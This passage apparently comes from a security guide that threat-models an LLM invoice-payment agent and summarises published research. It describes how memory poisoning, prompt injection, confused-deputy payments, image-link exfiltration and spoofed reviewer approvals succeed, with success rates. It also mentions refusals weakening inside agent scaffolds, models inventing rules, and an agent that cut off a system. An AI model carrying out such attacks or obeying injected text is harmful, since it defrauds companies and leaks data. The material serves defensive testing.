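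Consolidation replaces several entries with a shorter one and can erase their origin. Suppose N6 combines an email, a portal page and an old note into the sentence "This supplier changed banks in March." The new note has N6 as its author, although a supplier made the claim. Ouyang and Hou explain that a digital signature doesn't solve this, because the agent did write the note and its signature is valid. In their simulated tests, a defence that checked only signatures stopped one of three memory attacks and missed the one that worked through summaries. In that attack, the model assembled the instruction from harmless-looking pieces, so the attacker never had to put the complete instruction into memory. A defence would have to carry a record of the original sources into the new note.

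Shared memory lets one person's input affect someone else. The hospital agent had a single memory for all staff, so any user could plant an entry that a doctor would later rely on. The same could happen if the company's purchasing software read the invoice assistant's notes. Leong adds that one model might store an instruction without acting on it, and a different model might later read and follow it. He infers this from testing the models separately and did not demonstrate it with a shared memory.

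### Memory control-flow attacks

An agent's control flow is which tools it uses and in what order. Xu and colleagues define a memory control-flow attack as one in which a stored instruction changes that flow during a later, harmless task. In the invoice assistant, for example, a saved note could lead N4 to skip the portal lookup. The attack would succeed only when N4 skipped the lookup, not when the note was saved.

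The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two agent-building libraries, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They chose 36 real tools from each library and made a safe and a risky version of each. By default, the agent's instructions favoured the safe version, and the risky one's description marked it as harmful. The attacker could only talk to the agent as an ordinary user would. After the agent had saved the attacker's instruction, the researchers cleared the conversation in most tests, so that any effect had to come from memory. They then gave it ordinary tasks and calculated

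ASR = S / |X|

where ASR is the attack success rate, X is the set of ordinary tasks, |X| is the number of tasks in it, and S is the number in which the agent's tool use deviated in the way the attacker wanted.

| What the stored instruction did | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Made the agent choose the risky tool | 97.2–100% |
| Made the agent carry out steps in an unsafe order | 52.8–69.4% |
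| Affected unrelated kinds of task | 97.2–100% |
| Continued to work over more than 30 rounds | 100% |
| Continued to work after a user corrected the agent | 100% |

With an empty memory, or one containing only harmless entries, the rate was 0% in every test, so neither memory itself nor the tasks caused the deviations. When users told the agent that it had made a mistake, it still went back to the risky tool in later tasks because the instruction remained in memory.

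The rates are high partly because the agents were using memory as intended. The attacker's text was written as a user's preference, and the default prompt told the agent to put stored preferences ahead of general guidelines. Removing that instruction made little difference. In the test on choosing a risky tool, the success rate was still 94.4% for GPT-5 mini and Claude and 100% for Gemini. A supplier can't state preferences to the invoice assistant as a user, so its route is less direct than these attackers'. Its text has to make it into N6's summary, so the closer comparison is with the tests that used summarised memory, where 61% to 64% of attempts succeeded.

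Xu and colleagues also tried storing user preferences separately from the developer's rules and telling the agent that the rules took priority. The attack's success rate in getting the agent to choose a risky tool fell to 2.8% for Claude with LangChain but stayed at 100% for Gemini with LlamaIndex. The agents sometimes received both the rule and the conflicting preference and still followed the preference.

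### Storing an instruction and acting on it

Leong measured separately whether a model stored an attacker's instruction and whether it later followed that instruction. Each run had four sessions, with the conversation wiped after each one. In the first session, a user asked the agent to find compliance rules in the company's documents and save them. One of the documents was the attacker's memo, which told the agent to forward outgoing emails to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the email to the attacker.

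The main experiment covered nine models that anyone can download. Leong tested each with no defence and with six different defences, 40 times per combination, and ran an equal number of control sessions without an attack, for 5,040 runs in all. He chose models that had carried out the attack in an earlier screening. They stored the instruction in every attack run, so the results show only whether a defence stopped them from acting on it.

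| Defence | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88.6% |
| Filters on the user's request (two versions) | 88.9% each |
| Checks on retrieved documents (two versions) | 88.9% each |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 77.8% |
| Removing the memory-recall tool | 11.1% |

The filters on the user's request could not catch the memorandum, because it arrived from the document store. The checks on retrieved documents examined it but let it through every time. They relied on a classifier built from 60 examples and on a very small language model. Leong also showed the memorandum to three larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each flagged it all 50 times and raised no false alarms on harmless compliance documents. However, he tested these models on only one attack document and not as part of a working agent.

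Without the recall tool, agents could see the names of stored facts but not their contents. Eight of the nine models then never sent the email to the attacker. The overall attack success rate of 11.1% came entirely from QwQ-32B, which had refused to send the email when it could read its memory but sent it in all 40 runs when it couldn't. That reversal did not recur when Leong restarted the software, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

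How much this defence reduces an agent's usefulness is largely unknown. Agents attempted the task in every control session, but they only had to write an email and needed nothing from memory. Leong did not measure tasks that depend on stored information. During the attack runs, one model stopped working on the email in all 40 sessions after finding the recall tool missing, and two others invented rules to replace the ones they couldn't read. In the invoice assistant, the same defence would prevent N4 from reading any of N6's notes. Payments could continue, but the company would lose nearly all the benefit of the assistant's memory.

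The defence also left the attacker's document in place. Leong tested the defence on other models hosted by Amazon, and three bypassed it by searching the documents again. The attack succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with GPT-OSS-120B and 13 of 40 with GLM-5. In separate tests on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1, he removed both recall and document search from the final session, and none of 905 attacks succeeded. The company would therefore have to remove a false claim from N3's vendor documents as well as from memory. Deleting one memory entry may not be enough either, because four of the nine downloadable models regularly saved the memorandum as several entries.

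Leong ran the attack without defences on 29 hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Seven sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven did so less often. Claude Opus 4.5 never saved the instruction. Three other Claude models sometimes saved the attacker's address, but only as part of a security warning.

When the user asked only for a draft, the attack never succeeded against GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol or Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40 runs each. But these models sent almost no email to anyone in those runs, so a stored instruction had little chance to take effect. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the message, the attack succeeded in 20 of 20 runs for GPT-5.4, 5 of 20 for GPT-5.6-sol and 6 of 20 for Haiku. For GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku, the wording in memory seemed to matter. They forwarded the email in 11 of 17 runs where memory contained a plain instruction,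 and in none of the 23 where it contained a warning, a request for verification or no mention of the address.

Two other misleading zeros came from errors in the test setup. An early version left the document store empty, so none of the 210 attacks could work. In another version, a bug discarded the text that models tried to save. After Leong fixed it, GPT-5.1's result changed from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10. An analyst who tests N6 should therefore confirm that the hostile text reached the stage, read what the stage saved, and give a later run a chance to act on it. Leong's rates come from simulated tools and one attack scenario, so they don't predict how often a supplier would succeed against a real company.

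### Worksheet rows for N1, N3, N5 and N6

The earlier worksheet already covers hidden text at N1, doctored documents at N3, false confirmations at N5 and false notes at N6. The analyst can now add these rows:

| Stage | Who controls the input | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Next stage reached | Existing control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N1 Mail intake | Any sender | Reads a different version of the email from the one an employee sees | An employee who checks the email finds nothing wrong | N2 | None |
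| N1 Mail intake | Any sender | Accepts an invented quotation as an earlier message | A false approval looks like company correspondence | N2 | None |
| N3 Retrieval | Any sender, through the order number | Fetches a genuine but expired contract | Later comparisons use the wrong terms | N4, and N7 through shared state | None |
| N3 Retrieval | Any sender, through the supplier's name | Returns another supplier's document | Confidential prices enter the prompt | N4, and N7 through shared state | N7, if it notices the prices in the reply |
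| N5 Portal lookup | The supplier, or whoever controls its portal | Follows an instruction on the page | Company data may go into a form on the portal | N6, and N7 through shared state | None |
| N6 Note-keeper | Everyone who wrote text earlier in the run | Saves a supplier's request as a general rule | The rule may affect payments to other suppliers | N4 in later runs | None |
| N6 Note-keeper | Everyone who wrote text earlier in the run | Combines several sources into one note | Nobody can tell who made which claim | N4 in later runs | None |

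## Stages that plan, check and act

The remaining stages of the invoice assistant make decisions. N2 picks a branch, N4 writes a plan, N7 approves the proposal or objects, and N8 pays the supplier and sends the reply. A false invoice costs the company money only if N4 proposes the payment, N7 approves it and N8 carries it out.

### Routing

N2 reads the supplier's text and labels it as an invoice, a reminder or something else. Ordinary code can reject a label that isn't on the allowed list, so an attacker can't use N2 to create a new branch. But the code can't detect when N2 has picked the wrong label from the list.

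The harm depends on where each branch leads. Suppose the developers let reminders skip N3 and N5, because a reminder concerns an invoice that the assistant has already checked. A criminal could then word a new invoice as a reminder and avoid both the contract and the portal. The message would contain no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing. The opposite error, filing a genuine invoice under "something else", would only make the company pay late. Tests of N2 should count the two errors separately, because high overall accuracy could hide the dangerous one.

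The closest published evidence comes from tool selection, where a model picks one tool from a list. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack that publishes a tool with a misleading description and succeeded up to 96.7% of the time against GPT-4o. A supplier has less power than that attacker. It can't add a branch to N2 or rewrite an existing branch's description, but it can make its message look as if it belongs on a particular branch.

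### Planning

N4's goal is to find out whether the company owes the money. If text in its prompt replaces that goal with another, such as settling the invoice before a deadline, every later step may look sensible given the new goal. A plan can also keep the right goal but include an extra step, such as sending the supplier a list of open orders, or omit a necessary one, such as the portal lookup.

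Dropped steps are the hardest to notice because, unlike added steps, they leave no tool call in the log. To find one, an analyst has to compare the log with a list of the steps that every payment requires. N5 won't catch the omission, because nothing enforces what a plan must contain when N4 delegates work to it.

Two attacks that Shahriar and colleagues describe show how outside text can change a plan. In the first, Chen and Yao added invented conversation turns to a model's input. The model treated them as real and started on the attacker's task, with a success rate of 92% on GPT-4o. The invented email thread at N1 could work in much the same way. The second attack, AI2, led agents to assemble a harmful instruction from harmless-looking entries in their own databases, and succeeded 84.3% of the time on average. The filter checked only the request, which contained nothing harmful. A clean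 email could likewise lead N4 to a bad plan if vendor documents and old notes supplied the rest of the instruction.

Plans can also go wrong without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks OpenClaw for a basic security check, and the agent changes firewall settings and restarts services until nobody can reach the system. Each tool call has a plausible justification, so a reviewer who judges the calls one at a time might approve them all.

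Working step by step may also make a model less likely to refuse. In an experiment summarised by Shahriar and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same malicious requests while adding the parts of an agent one by one. On its own, the model refused every request. Clear refusals fell to 93.3% when the researchers moved the user's goal into the system prompt, to 73.3% when the agent produced its actions over several steps, and to 53.3% when it also received a running record of events. When the goal stayed in the user's message, the attacks failed even with the other parts in place. The requests came from a malicious user, so the figures don't predict how N4 would respond to a supplier. They are still a reason to test N4 inside the whole assistant, since the model may be more cautious on its own.

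### Review

N7 can review a summary of the work or the underlying material, and each choice has a weakness. A summary could hide a changed account number from N7, as it could from the employee at the approval screen. N4 would have written the summary, so an attack that succeeded against N4 would also affect N7's input.

In the actual design, N7, the reviewer, receives the supporting material and, through shared state, the supplier's email. This lets it check the account number, but it also lets the supplier write text aimed at N7. N7 is exposed in the same way as the recruiting tool that reads a doctored CV. Text in an email could pass through N2 and N4 without affecting them and change only N7's verdict. N7 would then be the manifestation stage, where the attack's effect first appears, although the text entered at N1.

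OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses a model to judge whether each attack worked. According to Shahriar and colleagues, later researchers found that the injections could also influence the judge, which made its scores less reliable as attacks became more sophisticated.

An attacker may be able to influence the reviewer without addressing it. Zhou and Wang, also in the survey, rewrote retrieved text to change how certain it sounded. Some agents then checked too much, using up to 194% more tokens, while others stopped too early and lost roughly 22% in accuracy. At N7, a confidently worded document might cut the review short, and a hesitant one might send the work back to N4 repeatedly.

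A reviewer may also be looking for a different kind of error. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested LAMBDA, a data-analysis system in which one model writes code and another inspects it. The inspector catches malformed actions, but the paper notes that this is not a security review. N7 has the same limitation if its instructions mention only amounts, since it could approve a payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

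### The confused deputy

N8 can make payments from the company's bank account, but a supplier can't. If a supplier's text leads N8 to make a payment, the bank receives a valid request from an authorised customer. Security engineers call a program in N8's position a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority induces it to act on their behalf.

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), based the idea on events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain what went wrong. The compiler, unlike ordinary users, had permission to write to the system's billing file. When a user named that file for the debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler could write there and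 let it overwrite the billing records.

The check worked as designed, but it tested whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, when the compiler was acting for a user who had none. The incident convinced Hardy that systems needed capabilities, which are references to a file or other resource that carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a reference that carried permission to write to the billing file, and the user had no such reference.

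In NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a news site, adds that the traditional fixes don't apply to LLMs. One reason is that Hardy's compiler received the file name from a known user through a known input, so a program could have applied that user's permissions. N4's prompt, by contrast, mixes text from the company, several suppliers and old notes, and its proposal doesn't reliably show whose words led to it. A permission check at N8 therefore can't reliably identify whose authority to test.

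Capabilities could still limit the damage. For example, the company's purchasing system could issue an authorisation for a particular order, amount and account, and the payment tool could reject any payment without one. The supplier's text might still confuse the model, but it couldn't supply the missing authorisation. David C advises reducing both the risk and the impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* also quotes him as saying that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of LLMs. A company that lets the invoice assistant pay without human approval would have to decide how large a fraudulent payment it could tolerate.

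### Tool calls

N8 acts by calling tools with arguments such as an amount, an account number and a payment reference. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list ambiguous argument types and unsafe ways of joining arguments among the weaknesses of tool interfaces. For example, a tool that accepts amounts as text may pay the wrong sum, because "4.200" means four thousand two hundred in Germany and just over four in Britain. Stricter types would prevent that error, but they would not stop a payment to a criminal, because the criminal's account number is as well formed as the supplier's.

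When a program inserts an argument into a command or a database query, a bad argument can run as code. Suppose N3 builds its query by pasting in the order number from the email. A sender could put an ordinary SQL injection in the email, and the model would pass it to the database. Such flaws are common in agent software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws in 11 frameworks. Shahriar and colleagues' survey includes AgentFuzz, a testing tool that follows chains of functions from outside text to dangerous operations. It found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source agents.

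Tests with simulated tools can miss such failures. In RAS-Eval, another benchmark in the survey, agents showed 32 kinds of failure with real tools and 16 with simulated ones. An analyst testing N8 would learn more from the bank's test environment than from a simulated tool that accepts every payment.

Attackers can also exploit the delay between a check and the action that follows it. Jones and colleagues, also cited in the survey, tested agents that look at a picture of the screen, decide where to click and then click. They got an agent to submit a payment with a single click by placing a harmless-looking button over a hidden page element. N8 would have a similar weakness if it read the account number from shared state after N7's approval, because another stage could change the number between the approval and the read. N8 should pay from the exact proposal that N7 approved.

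A tool's credentials determine how much harm a wrong call can do. N8 needs to pay approved suppliers and reply to their emails. If its credentials also allow it to add payees or read the whole mailbox, a single error can do far more harm. Shared credentials also make errors harder to investigate. Shahriar and colleagues note that when an agent works through a user's logged-in session, investigators can't use the logs to tell its actions from the user's.

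### Final output

N8's reply goes to the supplier, who may be the attacker, so a mix-up of vendor documents at N3 can leak confidential prices directly.

An attacker who isn't the recipient can use links instead. A web address can include extra text, and many programs fetch images as soon as they display a message. If a model puts confidential data into an image's address, the program may send that data to the attacker without anyone clicking. A normal link sends the data when someone clicks it. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack called Imprompter, which got commercial assistants, including Mistral's Le Chat, to send out personal information with about 80% precision. A check of N8's output therefore has to cover link addresses and recipients as well as the visible text.

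Several harmless answers can also add up to a leak. In Wang and colleagues' example, someone asks a data agent for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total excluding the North, where there is only one taxpayer. The difference is what that taxpayer paid. Each answer would pass a check on its own, so the check has to account for what the person asking has already learned.

### Where published attacks take effect

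An analyst with limited time might want to test the weakest stages first. A survey by Shahriar and colleagues, whose current version covers 274 papers, appears to rank the stages. They divide an agent's work into eight stages and record where the failure appears in each of 78 attack papers. A paper can count under several stages, so the counts total 127.

| Stage in the survey | Papers | Closest part of the invoice assistant |
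| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 54 | Every stage that uses a model |
| Action selection | 41 | N4's choice of steps and tools |
| Execution | 9 | N8 |
| Planning | 7 | N4 |
| Perception | 6 | N1 and N2 |
| Observation | 5 | N5, reading the portal's answer |
| Retrieval | 5 | N3, and N4's reading of old notes |
| Reflection | 0 | N7 |

These counts measure researchers' attention better than weakness, because a paper counts once whether its attack succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. The survey contains no paper that attacked an agent through its reflection output, so the zero for reflection doesn't mean that reviewers withstood attacks.

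Convenience probably explains much of the pattern. In a separate count of where attacks enter, 56.8% of the papers used attacks that entered through the conversation, meaning the user's query or the system prompt. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that researchers favour this route because it needs no tools, memory or second agent. Similarly, every agent reasons and most choose actions, but simple ones have no reflection stage to attack. Benchmarks have the same gap. Of 25 benchmark papers in the survey, 14 test tool responses and 9 test user queries, while one tests persistent memory and none tests reflection output.

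How attacks are classified also matters. In its discussion of stages, the survey treats Zhou and Wang's work on how much agents verify as an attack on reasoning, but elsewhere it lists the work as an attack on self-correction. Another author might have counted it under reflection.

The counts don't rule out the possibility that researchers tried to attack reviewers, failed and didn't publish. But there is no benchmark for reflection output, and injections could influence at least one model judge, so it would be unwise to treat N7 as the safest stage. The company can rely less on published results for N7 than for N4, so it has more reason to run its own tests on N7.

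### The same attacks on six data-analysis agents

Running the same attacks on several systems gives better evidence of where they are weak. Wang and colleagues did this with six data agents, which answer questions about a company's data by writing database queries and code. Four were open-source systems (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two were commercial services (Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent).

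The researchers identified eight vulnerabilities. When interpreting data, the agents had no rule for choosing between conflicting sources and didn't verify where content came from. When executing a task, they could run queries that used extreme amounts of computing resources, get stuck reconciling results from different programming languages, or continue a search indefinitely. The other three vulnerabilities concerned policy. Agents failed to retain rules during long sessions, used a shared database account with more access than the user had, and didn't track what several answers revealed together. The shared account makes the agent a confused deputy, since the database checks only the agent's permissions and not the user's.

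The researchers derived 14 attack techniques from these vulnerabilities, with 25 test inputs for each. They ran 2,025 tests to compare the six systems and another 1,050 to repeat the attacks on DB-GPT with three different models, for a total of 3,075. Every system was open to attack through at least five of the eight vulnerabilities, and every vulnerability appeared in at least three systems. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the techniques.

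| Attack | Four open-source systems | Databricks | BigQuery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant code for the agent to run | 16–68% | 0% | Not tested |
| Plant a false claim about access rights | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| Combine permitted queries to rebuild protected data | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| Plant a false rule in a document that contradicts the database | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |
| Add a forged policy that looks newer or more complete | 8–68% | 80% | 88% |
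| Send the agent down many unproductive lines of analysis | 4–68% | 76% | 16% |

Databricks blocked nearly every attempt to make it take an unauthorised action, often citing a policy. But it accepted misleading documents in 80% of the tests in two categories. A team that tested only for unauthorised actions would have thought it almost immune to attack. In the invoice assistant, the comparable attack is a supplier's document presented as a replacement for the signed contract. The document contains no request for a forbidden action, but it gives N7 false terms to compare with the proposal.

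In DB-GPT, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.2 reduced the success rate of attacks using planted code from 68% to 16%, but raised the rate for planted database queries from 24% to 48%.

Malfunctions can also lower a system's attack success rate. DataInterpreter seemed relatively secure because it often failed to connect to the database, so attacks never reached the database. Yet 9.3% of the attempts to make it take unauthorised actions affected the host machine, the network or files outside its workspace, the highest share among the open-source systems. No such attempt had these effects in DB-GPT, which ran code in an isolated container.

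The percentages are rough because a single test input changes a rate by four points. They also combine different kinds of success. An unauthorised action counted if it had any effect, a misleading document counted if the answer came within 10% of the attacker's figure, and an attack on resources counted if it made the task cost more than five times the normal amount. The researchers chose the inputs to cover varied forms of each attack, so the rates don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

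### Fact-checking pipelines with different weak stages

Systems with the same sequence of stages can fail at different points. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) studied four fact-checking systems. Each takes in a claim, retrieves evidence, and compares the two to decide whether the claim is true. An attacking model reworded each claim without adding hidden instructions, while trying to preserve its meaning. The attack succeeded if the system reached the wrong verdict. The attacking model had ten attempts per claim and saw only the verdict after each one.

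The researchers used 500 political claims. They then tested a defence in which another model simplified the wording before the claim entered the pipeline.

| System | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate | Attack success rate with simplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 97.02% | 58.28% |
| Verifact | 82.40% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ICL | 71.20% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
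| Perplexity | 86.20% | 19.95% | 10.43% |

ClaimBuster, an older system, was weak at retrieval because it finds evidence by matching words, and rewording often left it with nothing relevant. Its attack success rate should be read with caution because the researchers counted "not enough information" as a wrong verdict. ICL, which uses web search and a language model, seemed to be weak at comparing complex wording with simpler evidence. This would explain why simplification helped ICL most, reducing the attack success rate by about 65%. Perplexity, which searches the web in real time, was the most resistant overall.

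Bethany and colleagues caution that they inferred these weak stages from patterns in the results and did not isolate each stage experimentally. They ran each attack only once, on one dataset. Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool, which is an exception to the link they report between higher accuracy and greater resistance. Many successful rewrites added words such as "might" and "potentially", so some may have changed the claim's meaning. Nobody checked this by hand.

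The analyst can run the missing experiment on the invoice assistant. If N7 approves a false invoice, N3 may have fetched the wrong contract, or N7 may have misjudged the right one. Giving N7 the correct contract by hand and repeating the test would show which stage failed. Without that step, the company might rewrite N7's instructions when the fault is in N3's search.

The assistant's replies can also help an attacker, even when they give only a verdict. Against ICL, the success rate rose from 20.11% to 30.35% when the attacking system could use the results of all its earlier attempts to improve the next one. A dishonest supplier could learn from N8's replies in the same way, especially if they identified which check had failed.

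### Worksheet rows for N2, N4, N7 and N8

The earlier worksheet covers false notes at N4 and unverified accounts at N8. These rows add N4's other three inputs and the remaining failures. The row for N2 assumes that reminders skip N3 and N5.

| Stage | Who controls the input | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Next stage reached | Existing control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2 Router | Any sender | Labels a new invoice as a reminder | The invoice avoids the contract and portal checks | N4 | N7, without the contract or portal result |
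| N4 Planner | Any sender, through the invoice | Adopts the goal of paying instead of checking | Later steps favour payment | N5 | N7 |
| N4 Planner | Suppliers who wrote vendor documents | Adds a step that a document suggests | Company data may go to the portal | N5 | None, since N7 runs afterwards |
| N4 Planner | Suppliers whose words N7 quotes in an objection | Treats the quotation as the reviewer's advice | The new plan may drop a check | N5 | N7 |
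| N7 Reviewer | N4, which writes the proposal | Relies on a summary that omits the account number | A payment to the wrong account gets approval | N8 | None |
| N7 Reviewer | Any sender, through shared state | Follows text addressed to the reviewer | A false invoice gets approval | N8 | None |
| N7 Reviewer | Suppliers who wrote vendor documents | Prefers a newer document to the signed contract | The comparison uses false terms | N8 | None |
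| N7 Reviewer | Any sender, through shared state | Keeps returning the proposal | The loop uses up time and money | N4 | None, unless code limits the number of passes |
| N8 Payment and reply | N4, which proposes the amount | Misreads the number format | The supplier receives the wrong sum | None | None, if the error occurs after N7's review |
| N8 Payment and reply | Any stage that can change shared state | Reads the account number again after approval | Money goes to an account that N7 never saw | None | None |
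| N8 Payment and reply | Everyone who wrote text earlier in the run | Sends confidential data in a message or link | An outsider receives the data | None | N7, if it checks recipients and link addresses |

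## Handoffs between stages

Suppose the paper supplier's portal states that the supplier has a new bank account and that the company has already confirmed it. N5 reads the page and reports: "Order found. Amount €4,200. New account confirmed." When N7 reads this report during its review, the supplier's claim looks like a finding by the company's own software. N5 summarised the page accurately and N7 relied on another stage's report, so a test of either stage alone might find nothing wrong.

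Handoffs can fail in this way because a model's output doesn't show which part of its input produced it. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) writes an agent's choice of tool call as

y = F(q, C)

where F is the agent, q is the user's request, C is the content from outside and y is the resulting call. The next stage receives only y. If y names a bank account, that stage can't tell whether the account came from q or C.

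When agents divide a task, the agent that receives a result may lack the information needed to check it. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe one agent that builds the arguments for a tool call from untrusted data and another that runs the call. If the first extracts the wrong customer number, the second has no reason to doubt it and fetches the wrong customer's account. This is one of 193 threats in their catalogue. They generated the candidate threats with an AI model and had a specialist review them, but ran no attacks, so the catalogue can help readers decide what to look for but doesn't measure how often these failures happen.

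An attacker doesn't need access to the connection between two stages. As Chu points out, a compromised agent passes hostile content on through its normal interface. Encrypting the link between N5 and N7 would keep eavesdroppers out, but the false finding would still arrive intact.

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of boundary that current systems leave unchecked. A content boundary separates data from instructions, a delegation boundary separates a plan from what the agents do, and an identity boundary separates an agent from anything else that answers in its place.

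### Content boundaries: data or instruction?

Bappy and colleagues define a sound content boundary as

C_data ∩ C_instr = ∅

where C_data is the set of tokens that came from outside and C_instr is the set of tokens in the operator's instructions. The two sets should have nothing in common, but a model receives both in one prompt.

This definition suits N3 and N5, where outside text first enters, but is harder to apply further along. N4's plan is a genuine instruction to N5, yet it has to include details that the supplier wrote, such as the order number. N4 may also rephrase a supplier's request as a step of the plan. Because N4 generated those tokens, a check on their origin would class them as the company's instructions.

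A different test looks at what the content is about to do. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) studies skills, which are add-on packages that users install in an agent. Content from a skill may reach an operation that uses the agent's authority only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- something has validated the content for that operation
- the user has consented to that kind of use
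- a record of the content's origin is available where the system enforces its rules.

If the content meets none of them, the paper calls the flow a trust failure. For example, OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs inside an installed skill, so they run without the user's approval.

The new bank account would fail this test if N8 paid it. Checking the number's format does not validate it for a payment, no employee has agreed to the change, and N5's report no longer records where the number came from. The test therefore catches a false statement that contains no instruction. The third condition seems too lenient on its own, because a record that the number came from the portal protects the company only if N8, or code that runs before it, rejects numbers from the portal.

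### Delegation boundaries: is the plan enforced?

A planner's output is usually text in another model's prompt. It influences what happens next, but nothing guarantees that the other stages will follow it. Bappy and colleagues write the plan as π = ⟨s₁, s₂, …, s_k⟩, a list of k steps, and the steps that the agents actually carry out as π̂. Enforcement would require

π̂ = π

and would reject any run in which the two differed. Current frameworks instead let the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, accept a report that the work is complete. Someone who can influence that report can end the work early.

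Exact equality would be too strict for the invoice assistant, because N4 has to change its plan when N7 raises an objection. A more workable rule would list the steps that every payment requires and let the rest vary. It would also have to check each step's result, since N5 could look up the wrong order.

An agent can also follow a plan too faithfully. Chu notes that subordinate agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them independently. If a vendor document leads N4 to add "send the supplier our list of open orders", N5 receives a small task from the planner without the document that prompted it. Agents with little authority can also influence those with more, as when N5's report helps determine what N7 approves.

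Human approval may not help if the approver can't see what a plan will do. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that show one agent's stated purpose but not that a second agent will make a payment and a third will change a financial database. An employee who approves "Settle the paper supplier's invoice" may not know that the same click also updates the bank details on file.

### Identity boundaries: who is answering?

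According to Bappy and colleagues, current frameworks recognise an agent by its position in the graph. Whatever responds when the orchestrator calls the reviewer's position counts as the reviewer. They propose tying identity to a credential instead:

id(p) = aᵢ if and only if verify_cred(p, aᵢ) = 1

Here p is the process that responded, aᵢ is the agent that should have responded, and verify_cred is a cryptographic check that returns 1 if p holds that agent's credential. Retries are a weak point, because after a failed call the orchestrator calls the same position again and accepts a response from whichever process answers.

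How much this matters depends on how the developers connected the stages. If N7 is a separate service, someone who takes over its network address can respond in its place. An outsider can't easily do this if the invoice assistant is a single program that calls N7 as a function.

Impersonating N7 is easier if N8 looks for the approval in a shared message history. Any stage that writes to the history could add a sentence that resembles N7's approval, and so could a supplier whose email appears there in full. Storing the approval in a field that only N7's code can set would prevent this. Neither a protected field nor a signature would help if the supplier's text had caused N7 itself to approve the payment.

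### Merging results

When several stages write to shared state, the program needs a rule for combining what they write. Suppose the developers run N3 and N5 at the same time to save a few seconds, and both write to the "account number" field. N3 takes the number from the contract and N5 from the portal.

If the latest value replaces the earlier one, the program keeps the slower stage's value, which a supplier can exploit by making its portal respond slowly. If the program keeps both values, a later model has to choose between them and may pick the one with a confident explanation. A model that merges them into a summary may omit the disagreement.

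Bappy and colleagues call an attack on this step consensus poisoning. Several agents return results r₁ to r_m, and the orchestrator accepts one, r_k, without comparing it with the others, so an attacker needs to control only one agent. Requiring a majority helps only if the sources are independent. The invoice, the portal and a letter from the supplier would all give the same account, but all three come from the supplier.

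Merged state can also affect a later stage even when it contains no false statements. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a user asks to see customer data and then asks about quarterly revenue. An agent that takes the first request as context may combine the customer and financial tables, although the second question needs only a total. If the two requests go to different agents, nobody may notice that access has widened.

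### Conditional routing

In conditional routing, a value in the state determines which stage runs next. Ordinary code often makes the decision, but a model may have written the value, so the routing can be less safe than it looks. If N5 wrongly sets "order confirmed" to true, the code works as written and follows the branch for confirmed orders.

The analyst should examine failure branches as closely as normal ones. Suppose the assistant uses the amount on the invoice after three failed portal lookups, so that a broken website doesn't delay every payment. A dishonest supplier could then avoid the lookup by taking its portal offline, without sending the model any instruction. For every branch, the analyst should therefore record which values determine whether the agent takes it and who can influence those values, including by causing a failure.

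These are the most important handoffs to check in the invoice assistant:

| Handoff | What the receiver may assume | What could be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N4 to N5 | Every step serves the company | A vendor document supplied one of the steps |
| N5 to N7, through shared state | N5 verified what it reports | N5 only repeated the portal page |
| N7 to N4 | The objection is the reviewer's own view | It repeats a claim from the supplier's email |
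| N7 to N8 | N7 approved this exact payment | Another stage wrote the approval or changed the payment |

### Evidence from 147 recorded runs

Bappy and colleagues looked for such failures in TRAIL before testing any attacks. TRAIL is an existing collection of 147 traces (detailed logs of agent runs) in which people had labelled 836 errors. Some traces came from two-agent runs on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The others came from single-agent runs on SWE-bench Lite, which tests work on large code repositories.

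The researchers kept an error if an attacker could induce it, it occurred at the same point in several traces, and it damaged later steps. Four classes of error met all three conditions, covering 452 errors, or 54% of the total, in 108 traces.

| Class | Boundary | Errors | Traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection through retrieved content | Content | 154 | 102 |
| Consensus poisoning | Delegation | 110 | 78 |
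| Plan hijacking, which ends the work early | Delegation | 57 | 56 |
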